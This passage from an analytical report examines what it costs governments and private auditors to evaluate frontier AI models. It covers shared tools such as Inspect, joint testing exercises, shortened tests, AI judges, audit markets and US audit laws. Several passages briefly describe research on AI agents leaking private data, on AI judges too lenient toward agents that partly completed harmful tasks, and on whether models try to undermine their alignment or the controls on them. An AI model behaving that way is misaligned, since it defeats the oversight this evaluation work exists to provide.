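Money alone buys only the paid service. It can help indirectly with other access, because developers have reasons to invite a skilled, well-funded institute to find their mistakes, and this worked for AISI for nearly three years. But AISI's funding did not protect its access when Washington objected, even though Bloomberg, as Stan relays, calls it the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. Funding would also help little with a developer that expects the test to expose a violation, which is the case an enforcer most needs to be ready for.

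Regulators therefore need a legal right of access to enforce the rules, and how much they can learn from that access depends on how much money they have. The AI Act covers only models that developers put on the EU market, so the AI Office probably had no right to examine Mythos 5.1 while it was offered only to American organizations. Britain could make testing by AISI a condition of selling a model there. Such a law would cost little to write, but some developers might respond by releasing their models in Britain late, or not at all.

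## How far can shared tools and cheaper methods cut the bill?

An institute with access to a model still has to write the test tasks, set up a closed environment, connect the agent to the model, and write a program to mark the results. Much of this work is the same in London, Washington and Singapore, so governments could do it once and share it. They can also share finished results and lend each other specialists.

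Governments can currently save more on labor than on computing. IFP's budget for an equipped CAISI implies about $24.6 million a year for the 70 people who develop evaluations and standards, against $5.7 million for computing. If shared tools saved those people a quarter of their time, the saving would exceed the whole computing budget. Methods that mainly save tokens matter more to universities today, though they could matter to governments too if token needs keep growing.

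### A common framework

AISI released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, to the public in May 2024. An evaluation in Inspect has three parts. The *dataset* is a table of tasks, with the right answer or marking guidance for each. The *solver* is the procedure for getting an answer from the model, which can be a single prompt or a full agent scaffold. The *scorer* marks the result, for example by comparing text or by having a model grade it.

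The home page of UK AISI's *Inspect* framework gives an example evaluation, written in fewer than 20 lines of code, that tests whether a model can keep track of what people believe. In one item, a sweater starts in a bucket, Hannah moves it to the pantry, and the model has to work out where Hannah will look for it. The code prompts the model to reason step by step, then to criticize and revise its answer. A model also grades the answers, because they are free text.

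Inspect users can test another model by changing the model's name in a one-line command. Inspect logs each run, so a second team can read what the model wrote and check the scoring. It can also store a model's outputs, so a tester who only wants to fix the scorer doesn't have to pay for the same tokens twice.

AISI and two partners later added Inspect Evals, a library of ready-made tests. Allaire explained in *Announcing Inspect Evals* (2024) that organizations had been writing their own versions of the same benchmarks privately, which duplicated work and meant that nobody outside checked them for mistakes. Agent benchmarks had been especially slow to set up, and the library let users start several of them with a single command.

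The library has since grown from dozens of evaluations to more than 200, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. Apollo Research dropped its own framework after a three-month trial of Inspect, which offered "features which would take us months to build ourselves". METR has built its cloud testing platform on Inspect, and other governments use it too. The playbook also covers the surrounding infrastructure that most teams have had to work out from scratch, such as closed environments and systems for recording and paying for calls to developers' models.

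A new institute could probably save months of engineering this way, but it would still need people to invent tasks. The library mostly contains public benchmarks, and few match the thresholds in a developer's safety framework.

### What happened when governments tested together

Nine countries and the European Union belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, until recently called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members have run several joint exercises, mainly to compare methods.

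In the first, in autumn 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Their scores on a set of school math problems differed by more than 5 percentage points, although the experts met every week and two teams used the same worked examples in their prompts. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) attributes the gap to different limits on answer length and the code that extracted the final answer from the model's text. After the teams debugged the code together, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%.

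The reading test had no such bug, but scores still ranged from 73.3 for Britain to 82.7 for the United States. The Americans had spent more time improving their prompt and had asked the model to reason before answering. Testers who share a task set can therefore still elicit different levels of performance from the same model.

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2026) describes a second exercise, which tested safeguards in several languages. The third tested agents, and Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe it in full in *International Joint Testing Exercise*. Singapore led a test of fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Other members translated the tasks and tools and marked the results in languages such as Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu, which few institutes could have covered with their own staff. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office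 ran two open-source models on 119 hacking tasks, and several other members helped read the transcripts.

In June 2026, Singapore and Korea tried something more revealing. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, report a test of whether agents mishandle private data during ordinary office work. In one task, an agent had to send a meeting summary to a partner company without including a note about possibly suing it. The two institutes used the same twelve scenarios, the same three models, and the same model as judge, but each wrote its own test software. Korea built its version on Inspect. These are the results for Singapore's six scenarios, with 60 runs per model at each institute:

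| Model | Fully correct, Singapore's software | Fully correct, Korea's software | Correct and safe, Singapore's software | Correct and safe, Korea's software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38.3% | 41.7% | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| B | 58.3% | 35.0% | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| C | 50.0% | 43.3% | 23.3% | 26.7% |

Model B was fully correct most often in Singapore and least often in Korea. With this many runs, chance alone would rarely produce a 23-point gap. The countries' software differed in ways that could matter, including how the agent talked to a simulated user, how long it could continue, and whether its tools were real or imitations. If a rule required an agent to complete half of such tasks correctly and safely, Model B would pass in Singapore and fail in Korea.

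The disagreement was smaller on safety alone. Model B handled the data safely in every run in Singapore and in 98.3% of runs in Korea. A regulator concerned only with leaks would have reached the same verdict on this model with either pipeline.

The network completed its first guide to good practice in 2026. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide covers elicitation, logs, common bugs and the settings that make results comparable. It should narrow these gaps, but written guidance is unlikely to remove them, since three teams in weekly contact missed the parsing error in the first exercise.

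### Reusing results

Testers also save money when they can reuse a result that someone else has paid for. But reuse is difficult because testers often publish scores without the settings they used. LLaMA 65B, for example, scored 63.7 and 48.8 on the same exam questions because the testers had used different software.

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) proposes a common format for evaluation results. Each record lists who ran the test, where the result came from, the model and how the tester accessed it, the settings, and the scores and what they mean. It can also link to a file with every prompt, answer and tool call. Converters automatically translate logs from Inspect and two other popular frameworks. By May 2026, the public collection held results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, converted from 31 different formats.

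An enforcer could use the records to see whether the developer or an outside party ran each test and which settings are unknown, since the records mark those gaps instead of filling in defaults. When two results conflict, as with LLaMA, the collection keeps both. However, the automatic checks cover only a record's format, so a developer could submit a false score that passes them. An agency would still have to rerun part of the test before relying on the record in court.

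Hugging Face argues that reusing test results would save more than all the methods for shortening tests combined, even if it only halved the number of expensive runs. It gives the example of a developer, a university, an auditor and a journalist who each pay to run overlapping tests on the same models. The claim is plausible for tests that involve training a model, because nobody knows how to shorten them. For other agent tests it looks too strong, since shortening alone can remove half of the tasks or more. Reuse also helps little with a newly released model, which has no earlier results to reuse.

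### Shorter tests and what they preserve

The largest savings come from *static* tests, in which a model answers questions without using tools. Researchers found they could cut the computing for HELM, a large collection of such tests, by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank the models in nearly the same order. Another group shrank an exam of 14,000 questions to 100 and estimated the full score with an error of about 2%. Many questions are redundant, because a model that gets one right nearly always gets certain others right too.

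Less can be saved on agent tests, because they often contain only 50 or 100 tasks to begin with and each remaining task still needs a long run. Hugging Face estimates that their cost can be cut by a factor of 2 to 3.5. There is no general method for cutting the cost of tests in which the agent trains models, because the training itself is the expense.

The agent figure comes from Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*. His method uses past results to calculate how often earlier agents solved each task, and keeps only the tasks that they solved 30% to 70% of the time. The reasoning comes from the statistics of exams. If an agent solves a task with probability *p*, then

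information the task gives about the agent's ability = *p* × (1 − *p*)

The variance of a pass/fail result is 0.25 for a task the agent solves half the time, but only about 0.05 for one it solves 5% of the time. A task that all agents pass or all agents fail can't be used to tell which agent is better.

Across seven benchmarks, the filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. Rankings remained much more reliable than predicted scores when agents used a new scaffold. When Ndzomga chose tasks using some scaffolds and ranked agents that used a different one, the best selection method for each benchmark still put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order. The short tests explained 90% of the variation in full scores for familiar scaffolds, but only 65% for a new one.

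Enforcing most rules requires a model's score, or something close to it, because a regulator has to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold. A ranking is enough for a buyer who wants to know which of two agents is better, but the best model in a ranking may be on either side of the threshold.

The filter can remove the evidence that matters most. Suppose a hacking test has 100 tasks. Earlier models almost always solve 40 of them, solve another 40 about half the time, and almost never solve the last 20. The filter keeps only the middle 40. A new model that solves all 40 gets the same top ranking whether it can solve none of the hardest 20 or all of them. If a rule applies to attacks as hard as those 20, the shortened test can't show whether the model has crossed the threshold.

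Ndzomga himself warns against using the method where "absolute capability claims are needed". The method becomes reliable only after five to ten full runs with other agents, and a sudden jump in ability can make the selected tasks obsolete.

The same formula suggests that an enforcer would do better to keep the tasks that a model *at the threshold* would solve about half the time. These tasks would be hard for today's models, and the agency could skip the easy ones without losing much. But if no model has reached the threshold yet, the agency has no past results to help it find these tasks, and has to estimate difficulty from how long tasks take human experts.

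Two papers from September 2026 show that how well a short test works depends on what it is meant to preserve. *cua-speedrun* (2026) selects a subset of tasks for computer-operating agents that keeps their scores and ranking close to those on the full test. It checks the method by choosing tasks using every agent's results except one, then comparing the excluded agent's scores on the short and full tests. That is a sensible check for an ordinary new agent, but it gives less assurance about one far more capable than any in the data.

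*MemRiskBench* (2026) examines a method that selects tasks from every type of risk. The method's score for detecting high-risk models was only 0.345. An agency could therefore publish a short test that covers every type of risk in the law and still miss many high-risk models.

### Screening first

Testers can also save money by giving every model a cheap test and reserving the expensive one for models near the threshold. Flash-HELM applies this idea to rankings, testing all models roughly and the leaders in detail. France's national institute for AI evaluation advises testers with limited resources to start with lightweight tests and to determine in advance which results would change a decision.

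Screening first could save money for the hypothetical agency with $2 million a year and twenty releases to check. At the ceiling prices worked out earlier, running AISI's hacking suite on one model costs up to $195,000 with the 50-million-token cap and $9,750 with the 2.5-million-token cap. Testing all twenty releases at the higher cap could therefore cost $3.9 million. If the agency instead screened all twenty at the lower cap and tested only the five most worrying at the higher one, it would spend up to $195,000 on screening and $975,000 on full tests, a total of $1.17 million.

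Screening works only if it rarely clears a dangerous model. Since a test with a small token budget can miss most of a model's time horizon, the agency has to set the screening level far below the real threshold. Screening is most useful while dangerous models are still rare, because more models will exceed that level as they improve. If ten releases need a full test, the total comes to about $2.1 million, and the agency is over budget again.

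Forecasting would replace some long runs with predictions. If an agent's success rate rises by 5 points when its budget doubles from 5 to 10 million tokens, and by 5 more when it doubles again to 20 million, a tester might expect another 5 at 40 million. AISI is developing such methods, but still lists it as an open question whether testers can predict the results of expensive runs from cheap ones.

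In the third joint exercise, the two models gained almost nothing when testers doubled the budget from 2.5 to 5 million tokens. Seah and colleagues warned that this might not hold for more capable models, and in AISI's later hacking tests, some models were still improving at 50 million. A forecast based on the earlier models would have missed that improvement. For now, forecasts seem good enough for deciding which models need a longer test, but not for clearing a model without one.

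### Letting models do the marking

People still do much of the reading and judging, and AI could take over a large share of it. In the third exercise, two models judged whether agents had behaved safely, and human annotators judged the same runs. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the models disagreed with the humans about 23% and 28% of the time on average. Seah and colleagues found that disagreement reached 36% and 41% in the languages where the models did worst.

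The errors usually favored the agent. Some agents began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question. Human annotators failed them for partly complying, while some judges passed them because the harm was incomplete. In another case, a judge found that the agent had started the harmful task but still classified the outcome as an outright refusal.

Those judges date from 2025, and current models are much stronger. Better instructions also help. Singapore and Korea gave their 2026 judge between 5 and 15 yes-or-no questions for each task and made them as factual as possible. For example, they asked whether any email contained an API key (a kind of password for software) rather than "sensitive information". Baek and colleagues still found gaps in how the judge interpreted the questions, and staff had to write a new list for every task. Automating the conversation also introduced errors, because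 the model playing the human user sometimes stopped acting as one.

An agency can reduce the effect of a judge's errors by having staff check a sample. Suppose a judge marks 1,000 runs and gets 230 wrong. Staff could read 100 runs chosen at random and use them to correct the overall failure rate, at a tenth of the cost of reading everything. This works for a rule that limits how often something happens, but much less well for a rule that bans something outright, because a single violation will probably be among the 900 runs that nobody read.

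AI can also generate the tests. With Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, a researcher describes a situation in a few sentences, one model simulates the users and tools in it, and another scores the transcript. An agency could use such tools to search for violations, since a person can confirm a suspected violation by reading one transcript. When a tool finds nothing, the agency needs to know how often the tool misses real violations, and the leniency of past AI judges is a reason to be cautious.

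### What each government still has to pay for

Some tasks are too dangerous to publish. Canada's institute argues for openness about the purpose and methods of an evaluation, but would withhold task sets on hacking and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Close allies can exchange these task sets privately. Tests that rely on classified knowledge are harder to share, because each partner needs staff with the right clearances and a secure place to run the tests.

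Every new model also needs new runs, whoever owns the software. Governments could divide these runs among themselves, but they would save little at AISI's average cost. At that rate, running the ten-attempt hacking suite on twenty releases costs $156,000 in tokens. If Britain, the United States and the EU each did so, they would spend $468,000. Sharing one set of runs would save them $312,000 in total, less than the $351,000 a year that IFP allows for one employee. At the ceiling price the saving would be $7.8 million, so sharing saves more as runs get longer.

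An enforcer may still want to run its own evaluations, because a developer facing a fine could easily object to evidence from a foreign institute whose software and staff the court could not examine.

### Shared errors and leaked tasks

A fault in a shared tool can mislead every government that uses it, and the joint hacking tests contained several. In one task, the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", which caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. In another, both agents failed all ten attempts, and the records showed that the environment could not download a file the agent was trying to get. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. The agents could have worked around many of these faults, but they probably made both models look weaker than they were.

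Agreement among the three governments that ran those tests would not have ruled out an error, because a wrong file name misleads everyone who uses the task. The math error in the first exercise was found because the three institutes had written different code and got different answers. Outsiders can find bugs in public software, and more than 240 people have contributed to Inspect. It still seems worth paying a second team to rerun a sample of important tests with independent software, as Singapore and Korea did, even though this gives up part of the saving.

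Publishing tasks can also make scores misleading, because developers train their models on text from the internet, and a model that has seen the answers may score well without having the ability. In a test of dangerous abilities, this would produce a false alarm, which is expensive for the developer but fairly safe for everyone else. The problem is worse in a test of good behavior, since a model could learn to refuse the published requests and still comply with slightly different ones.

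Inspect partly solves this problem by separating the dataset from the solver and scorer, so a government can publish the software and keep the tasks private. But each time a tester runs a private task on a model hosted by the developer, the task passes through the developer's servers. The agency therefore needs either a promise that the developer won't keep the task or a steady supply of new ones.

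## Can a commercial audit market support itself?

A government that can't hire enough evaluators could leave the checking to private auditors, as Illinois has done. This works only if the auditing firms can stay in business with very few clients.

### Who sells AI assurance

*Assurance* is any service that gives outsiders a reason to trust a claim, and an audit is one kind. The British government's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) estimated that 524 firms in Britain supplied AI assurance, with 12,572 employees and a gross value added (roughly, revenue minus purchases from other firms) of £1.01 billion. Only 84 of the firms were specialists. The government thought the market could exceed £6.5 billion by 2035.

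Most of this business concerns everyday AI products. Since 2023, for example, New York City has required employers to obtain a yearly bias audit of software that screens job applicants. The auditor calculates a ratio for each sex and ethnic group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the group selected most often

If the software selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.75. An auditor can calculate this in a spreadsheet from the employer's records, and can sell the same service to thousands of employers.

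Accounting firms such as PwC offer to check how their clients govern and use AI. Certification firms compare a company's procedures with ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Frontier developers buy this kind of assurance too. Anthropic, for example, obtained an ISO 42001 certificate in January 2025. But the certificate covers the company's procedures and is little evidence of whether one of its models could carry out a cyberattack.

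Defense contractors and insurers have also entered the market. Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for clients, according to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026). Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, complained that many existing evaluations don't measure how often a model creates software vulnerabilities. The AI Underwriting Company, a start-up that raised $15 million in 2025, combines a standard for AI agents with audits and insurance.

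Nonprofits do much of the outside evaluation of frontier models, and they rely largely on donations. METR received $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a charitable funding program, and Curi reports that it takes no funding from frontier developers. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors.

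Twelve such organizations belong to the AI Evaluator Forum, which promotes standards for independent evaluation. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Bak-Coleman, a critic of the forum, traces much of the field's growth to donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity to where it does the most good. Whatever its effect on evaluators' independence, this funding makes their supply depend on the priorities of a few donors. It also makes it harder for commercial firms to compete, because a developer has less reason to pay for an evaluation that a respected nonprofit will do for free.

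### AVERI as a measure of scale

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a nonprofit that promotes audits of frontier developers. Miles Brundage, who formerly worked on policy at OpenAI, cofounded it in 2025. Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune in January 2026 that AVERI had raised $7.5 million toward a goal of $13 million, which would pay for 14 staff for two years. That is $6.5 million a year, or about $464,000 per person, close to the cost per head of the well-equipped CAISI that IFP proposed.

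AVERI develops standards and tools, and runs pilot projects to show that frontier audits can work, according to Brundage in *The Launch of AVERI*. It doesn't plan to become a large audit firm, so its budget doesn't measure what the whole field spends. Still, AVERI is the best-known organization devoted to frontier auditing, and it had raised less than a tenth of what AISI spends in a year, which shows how early the field is.

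Its backers include the large philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, the AI Underwriting Company, and several current and former employees of frontier developers. No donor provides a majority of the money. Five AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have also offered credits for using their models. Another backer, the nonprofit Fathom, sponsored SB 813, one of California's two new laws on AI auditors. So the same small network is paying to design the audits and campaigning for the laws that would create a market for them.

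### Four levels of assurance

AVERI's main proposal so far is Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper with contributors from dozens of organizations. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers of an audit can tell how much the auditor took on trust:

| Level | What it requires | Feasible now? | Rough cost of one audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A time-limited audit of a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | Yes, this is the best current practice | $200,000 to $400,000 |
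| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a look at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers | $0.9 million to $3.7 million |
| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions, covering all relevant systems and internal processes | No | Unknown |
| AAL-4 | Continuous verification that can rule out significant deception by the company | No | Unknown |

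Brundage and colleagues expect costs to rise with each level, and expect automation to remove only some of those costs. The dollar figures in the table are rough calculations made for this comparison, based on AVERI's cost of $464,000 per person per year. For AAL-1, the lower figure is the cost of five people for a month. The higher figure adds $195,000, the maximum computing cost of the hacking suite in the earlier example.

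For AAL-2, the best guide is Apollo Research's work at OpenAI. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside the company investigating whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them, including during training and internal use. That is two person-years of work, or about $930,000. Since the pilot covers only one kind of risk, a company-wide audit might need several such teams. Four would cost about $3.7 million.

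Auditing the whole company matters because a model can cause harm even if the developer never releases it. At AAL-2, an auditor might examine how the company divides its computing among projects, read records of safety decisions, and interview staff. The full audit scope in the paper covers deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by the model, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Few evaluators have expertise in all four, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that they subcontract or form consortia.

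Audits at AAL-3 and AAL-4 have no meaningful price yet because nobody knows how to do them. An auditor who wants to rule out deception has to establish that the company hasn't hidden a model, a training run or a set of bad test results. Someone must pay for research into how to do that before any firm can sell these audits.

### A handful of clients

The table implies a very small market. If five frontier developers each buy one AAL-1 audit a year, auditors earn between $1 million and $2 million in total. At AAL-2, they earn between $4.6 million and $18.6 million, enough to employ 10 to 40 people across the industry. The low end of the AAL-2 range wouldn't cover AVERI's planned budget.

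An auditor also has large costs before it signs its first client. It needs secure facilities, tests that developers haven't seen, and specialists who may be idle between audits. The price it has to charge is

price per audit = cost of doing the audit + fixed costs ÷ number of audits

Suppose each audit firm has fixed costs of $5 million a year and each audit costs another $1 million. One firm that audits all five developers can break even at $2 million per audit, while five firms with one client each must charge $6 million. Competition therefore makes these audits more expensive, at least until the number of clients grows, because every firm has the same fixed costs. Shared public tools such as Inspect reduce those costs. The likely result is two or three firms, each of which would lose a large part of its income if one client left.

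Auditors would have steadier business if their opinions expired. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold, for instance after a major change to the model, with automated monitoring between full audits. The main aim is to stop people relying on outdated results, but auditors would also be selling something closer to a subscription than a yearly audit.

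Liability is harder to deal with. In financial auditing, a single bad client can destroy a firm. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of the fraudulent energy company Enron. Suppose one AI audit in 1,000 clears a developer that then causes a billion-dollar disaster, and a court makes the auditor pay a fifth of the damages. The average cost is $200,000 per audit, which auditors could add to their fees. But the auditor held liable would owe $200 million, about thirty times AVERI's planned yearly budget.

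Without insurance or a legal cap on liability, a careful audit firm might refuse the work, or write an opinion so hedged that it is useless to a regulator. A cap would attract more firms, but a firm that can't lose much from a wrong opinion has less reason to get it right. Brundage and colleagues list clear liability rules among the conditions for the market to grow.

### Why buy an audit at all?

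Developers sometimes allow outside evaluation when no law requires it. Anthropic and OpenAI both expanded it this autumn, after the Hugging Face break-in and public pledges by their chief executives. But developers can scale back access they grant voluntarily. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised OpenAI's choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September.

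Business customers could provide steadier demand. Many large customers won't buy from an ordinary software supplier without an outside report on its security, and the supplier can give the same report to all of them. Brundage hopes that companies will add AI audits to their purchasing rules, and that governments will do the same in areas such as health and defense. A developer that stood to lose a billion dollars of contracts would have little reason to object to a $3.7 million audit.

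Customers ask for audits that protect them. A bank wants to know whether a model will leak its data or make costly mistakes. It has much less reason to pay for evidence that the model can't help someone build a biological weapon, because the victims would mostly be other people. Procurement could therefore support a healthy market in security and reliability audits while funding almost no audits of the catastrophic risks covered by the state laws. Governments are an exception, since they buy AI and also bear much of the cost of a disaster.

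Insurers seem better placed to support an audit market, because they pay when something goes wrong. If an audit reduces the yearly chance of a $300 million claim from 2% to 1%, it saves the insurer $3 million a year on average, and the insurer can reward the developer with a lower premium. There is a good precedent in electrical safety, where fire insurers helped finance Underwriters Laboratories in Chicago in the 1890s. It grew into the testing company UL Solutions.

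Fires were common enough for insurers to learn which products caused them. Nobody has comparable records of AI catastrophes, so an insurer can't easily tell how much an audit reduces the risk, if at all. Insurance also covers only part of the possible damage. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy said it was much lower. An insurer that won't pay more than $300 million has no financial reason to prevent losses above that amount. Insurance therefore looks more promising for everyday AI agents, where claims will be frequent and small, than for the disasters that frontier laws are meant to prevent.

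### What the laws would require

If customers and insurers won't pay for audits of catastrophic risk, most of the demand has to come from governments. These are the main measures in the United States:

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Outside checking required |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | A yearly audit of each large developer |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Law, with a registry due by 2029 | None, but they set criteria for auditors and require them to register |
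| Virginia HB 797 | Law | None, but a legislative commission must study how to license auditors |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill before Congress | Independent audits of the largest developers |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft from June | Ongoing verification, with a licensed verifier engaged twice a year |
| California AB 1 | Introduced on 7 December | Evaluators embedded in large developers |

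Illinois is the only state in the table that has made audits of frontier developers compulsory. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis written for California legislators, the auditor must describe its methods and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign the results. The Illinois Attorney General can read the report, while the public gets a summary. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase that has a clear meaning in accounting but not yet in frontier AI.

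California has moved to regulate auditors before requiring audits. AB 1405 bars unregistered firms from offering AI audits, and SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups on standards for independent verification organizations, according to the Transparency Coalition. These measures should keep out some incompetent firms, but they don't create demand for competent ones. California legislators have repeatedly proposed requiring audits and then dropped the requirement, including from SB 53 and a law on companion chatbots. An audit firm that had hired evaluators in anticipation of any of those requirements would have lost money.

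AB 1 would change this by having the state assign evaluators, so a developer couldn't choose a lenient one (Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, 2026). The Speaker of the Assembly is a coauthor of the bill and California's Attorney General is a sponsor, according to Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026). The bill also follows recommendations from a report by Governor Newsom's administration. Johnson's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes the expert group that Newsom had asked whether such evaluators should be compulsory.

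The bill would probably also give auditors more clients. It lowers the computing threshold from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵, according to Mowshowitz, and its strongest duties apply to developers that spend over $100 million a year on frontier research and development. The Illinois law instead uses a revenue threshold of $500 million. MiniMax and Z.ai, the two smaller Chinese developers mentioned earlier, would exceed California's spending threshold on computing alone, if the state counted that work as frontier research and could apply its law to them.

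At the federal level, the Great American AI Act has the more detailed scheme for auditors. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released it for comment as a discussion draft, so it is not yet a bill. A federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license verification organizations, set their qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules, and suspend those that broke them. It would also receive the audit results and refer possible violations to the Attorney General. Developers would hire the licensed firms and presumably pay them. Private auditors would reduce the government's hiring problem but not remove it, because reviewing applications and audit reports also takes skilled staff.

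The FRONTIER Act is further along, since it is already before Congress. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported on 15 September that OpenAI supported the bill's audit requirement, the company's first endorsement of a federal mandate for third-party assessment. Support from the largest potential customer makes a mandate more likely. It is also unsurprising, because OpenAI can easily afford an audit and has already arranged for outside assessors.

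### Will auditors appear in time?

Supporters of mandates can argue that auditors are scarce because no one is required to buy audits. Recruitment looks manageable on the figures above, since even at the upper AAL-2 estimate, auditing five developers would take only 40 full-time people. British assurance firms alone employ more than 12,000 people, although few of them could test a frontier model. Developers can afford to pay for talent, since an audit bill of $3.7 million is less than 0.1% of OpenAI's 2024 spending on computing for research and development.

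Illinois also gives firms until 2028 to prepare. Accenture is already working with Anthropic, and someone from UL Solutions contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*. Unlike a voluntary pledge, a law with a fixed date lets such companies hire before their first contract. The Transparency Coalition expects that licensing could make Virginia a good place for start-ups, because the state has many government technology contractors.

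The opposing case is that lawmakers can set a deadline for audits but can't ensure that the science behind them will be ready by then. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Business groups including the California Chamber of Commerce called the AI audit ecosystem "virtually non-existent" in a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes. The groups were opposing AB 1405, so they had a reason to exaggerate, but their complaint about missing standards is hard to dispute. Brundage, who wants far more audits, worries that auditors will end up "churning out zillions of low-grade audits" to meet deadlines and make a profit.

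Some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading developers, according to Curi. The industry replies that the research community has always been small and that former employees of developers are well suited to the work. Strict conflict-of-interest rules may be justified, but they would shrink the already small pool of people who know how to test a frontier model and are allowed to do it.

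New York City's experience with bias audits shows that a mandate may not create much demand for audits. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) checked the websites of 391 employers and found audits on only 18. Many of the others may have had no duty to publish one, but outsiders couldn't tell, because the law lets employers judge whether it covers their software. This is less of a problem for frontier AI laws, because a regulator can fairly easily keep track of a handful of large developers.

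A bigger danger for frontier audits is that every developer will buy one but most of the audits will be shallow. Suppose an Illinois developer receives two bids. In the first, two accountants would spend six weeks comparing its records with its safety framework, for about $107,000 at AVERI's cost per person. In the second, six evaluators would spend four months examining its models and decisions, for $930,000. If both reports satisfy the law, the developer will obviously choose the cheaper one, and the mandate will produce plenty of auditors, most of them accountants.

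Lawmakers could avoid this by specifying the level of assurance. A rule could require AAL-1 for all frontier developers at first, and AAL-2 for the largest once enough auditors are available, in line with what Brundage and colleagues recommend. But qualified auditors may remain scarce. The EU's Code of Practice excuses developers from using outside evaluators if they search early and can't find qualified ones. This exemption is fair to developers but gives them little reason to help the market grow. Without it, a regulator facing a shortage would be under pressure to approve weak auditors.

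Paying evaluators before there is enough work for them would address the shortage more directly. In June, Anthropic proposed government money or a pooled fund for evaluators, along with help for new organizations. Five developers contributing $3.7 million a year each could keep 40 evaluators employed, even in months when no one ordered an audit. The pool would do less for competition, because whoever ran it would decide which evaluators stayed in business.

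## What happens when the audited company pays the auditor?

Under the Illinois law, a developer chooses and pays its own auditor. Listed companies have bought audits of their accounts this way for about a century, and the results are well documented. Researchers also ran a large field experiment in India in which factories no longer chose or paid their auditors, and measured what changed.

### Enron and the price of honesty

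Britain made yearly audits compulsory for all registered companies in 1900. In the United States, the Securities Act of 1933 required companies selling shares to the public to publish accounts certified by an independent accountant. Congress considered giving the work to government auditors, but Arthur Carter, who led New York's society of accountants, argued for leaving it to private firms. When Senator Alben Barkley asked who audited the auditors, Carter replied, "Our conscience." Leaving audits to private firms spared the government from hiring a huge number of accountants, but it gave auditors a lasting reason to please the companies that paid them.

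Enron, an energy trading company, went bankrupt in December 2001. It had moved debts and losses into partnerships run by its own executives, and shortly before the bankruptcy it lowered the profits it had reported for 1997 to 2000 by nearly $600 million. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts every year. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. In February 2001, Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep such a risky client, noted that the fees could reach $100 million a year, and kept it. When an Andersen specialist objected to Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account.

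An auditor in this position does better by reporting honestly only if

chance that someone exposes a lenient report × loss if they do > added chance of losing the client by being honest × value of the client's future business

Suppose an AI auditor earns $1 million a year from one developer and expects to keep the work for ten years. If a critical report makes the developer 30 percentage points more likely to leave, writing one costs the auditor $3 million on average. If a lenient report has only a 5% chance of being discovered, discovery would have to cost the auditor $60 million, about nine times AVERI's planned yearly budget, to offset that $3 million.

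The US Congress responded to Enron and other scandals with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which changed several terms of this inequality. It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audit firms, which makes exposure more likely. It banned auditors from selling their audit clients services such as bookkeeping, financial system design, and internal auditing, which makes each client less valuable to the auditor. The company still pays the auditor, but the act moved the choice of auditor from the company's managers to a committee of independent directors, who should have less reason to punish an honest auditor.

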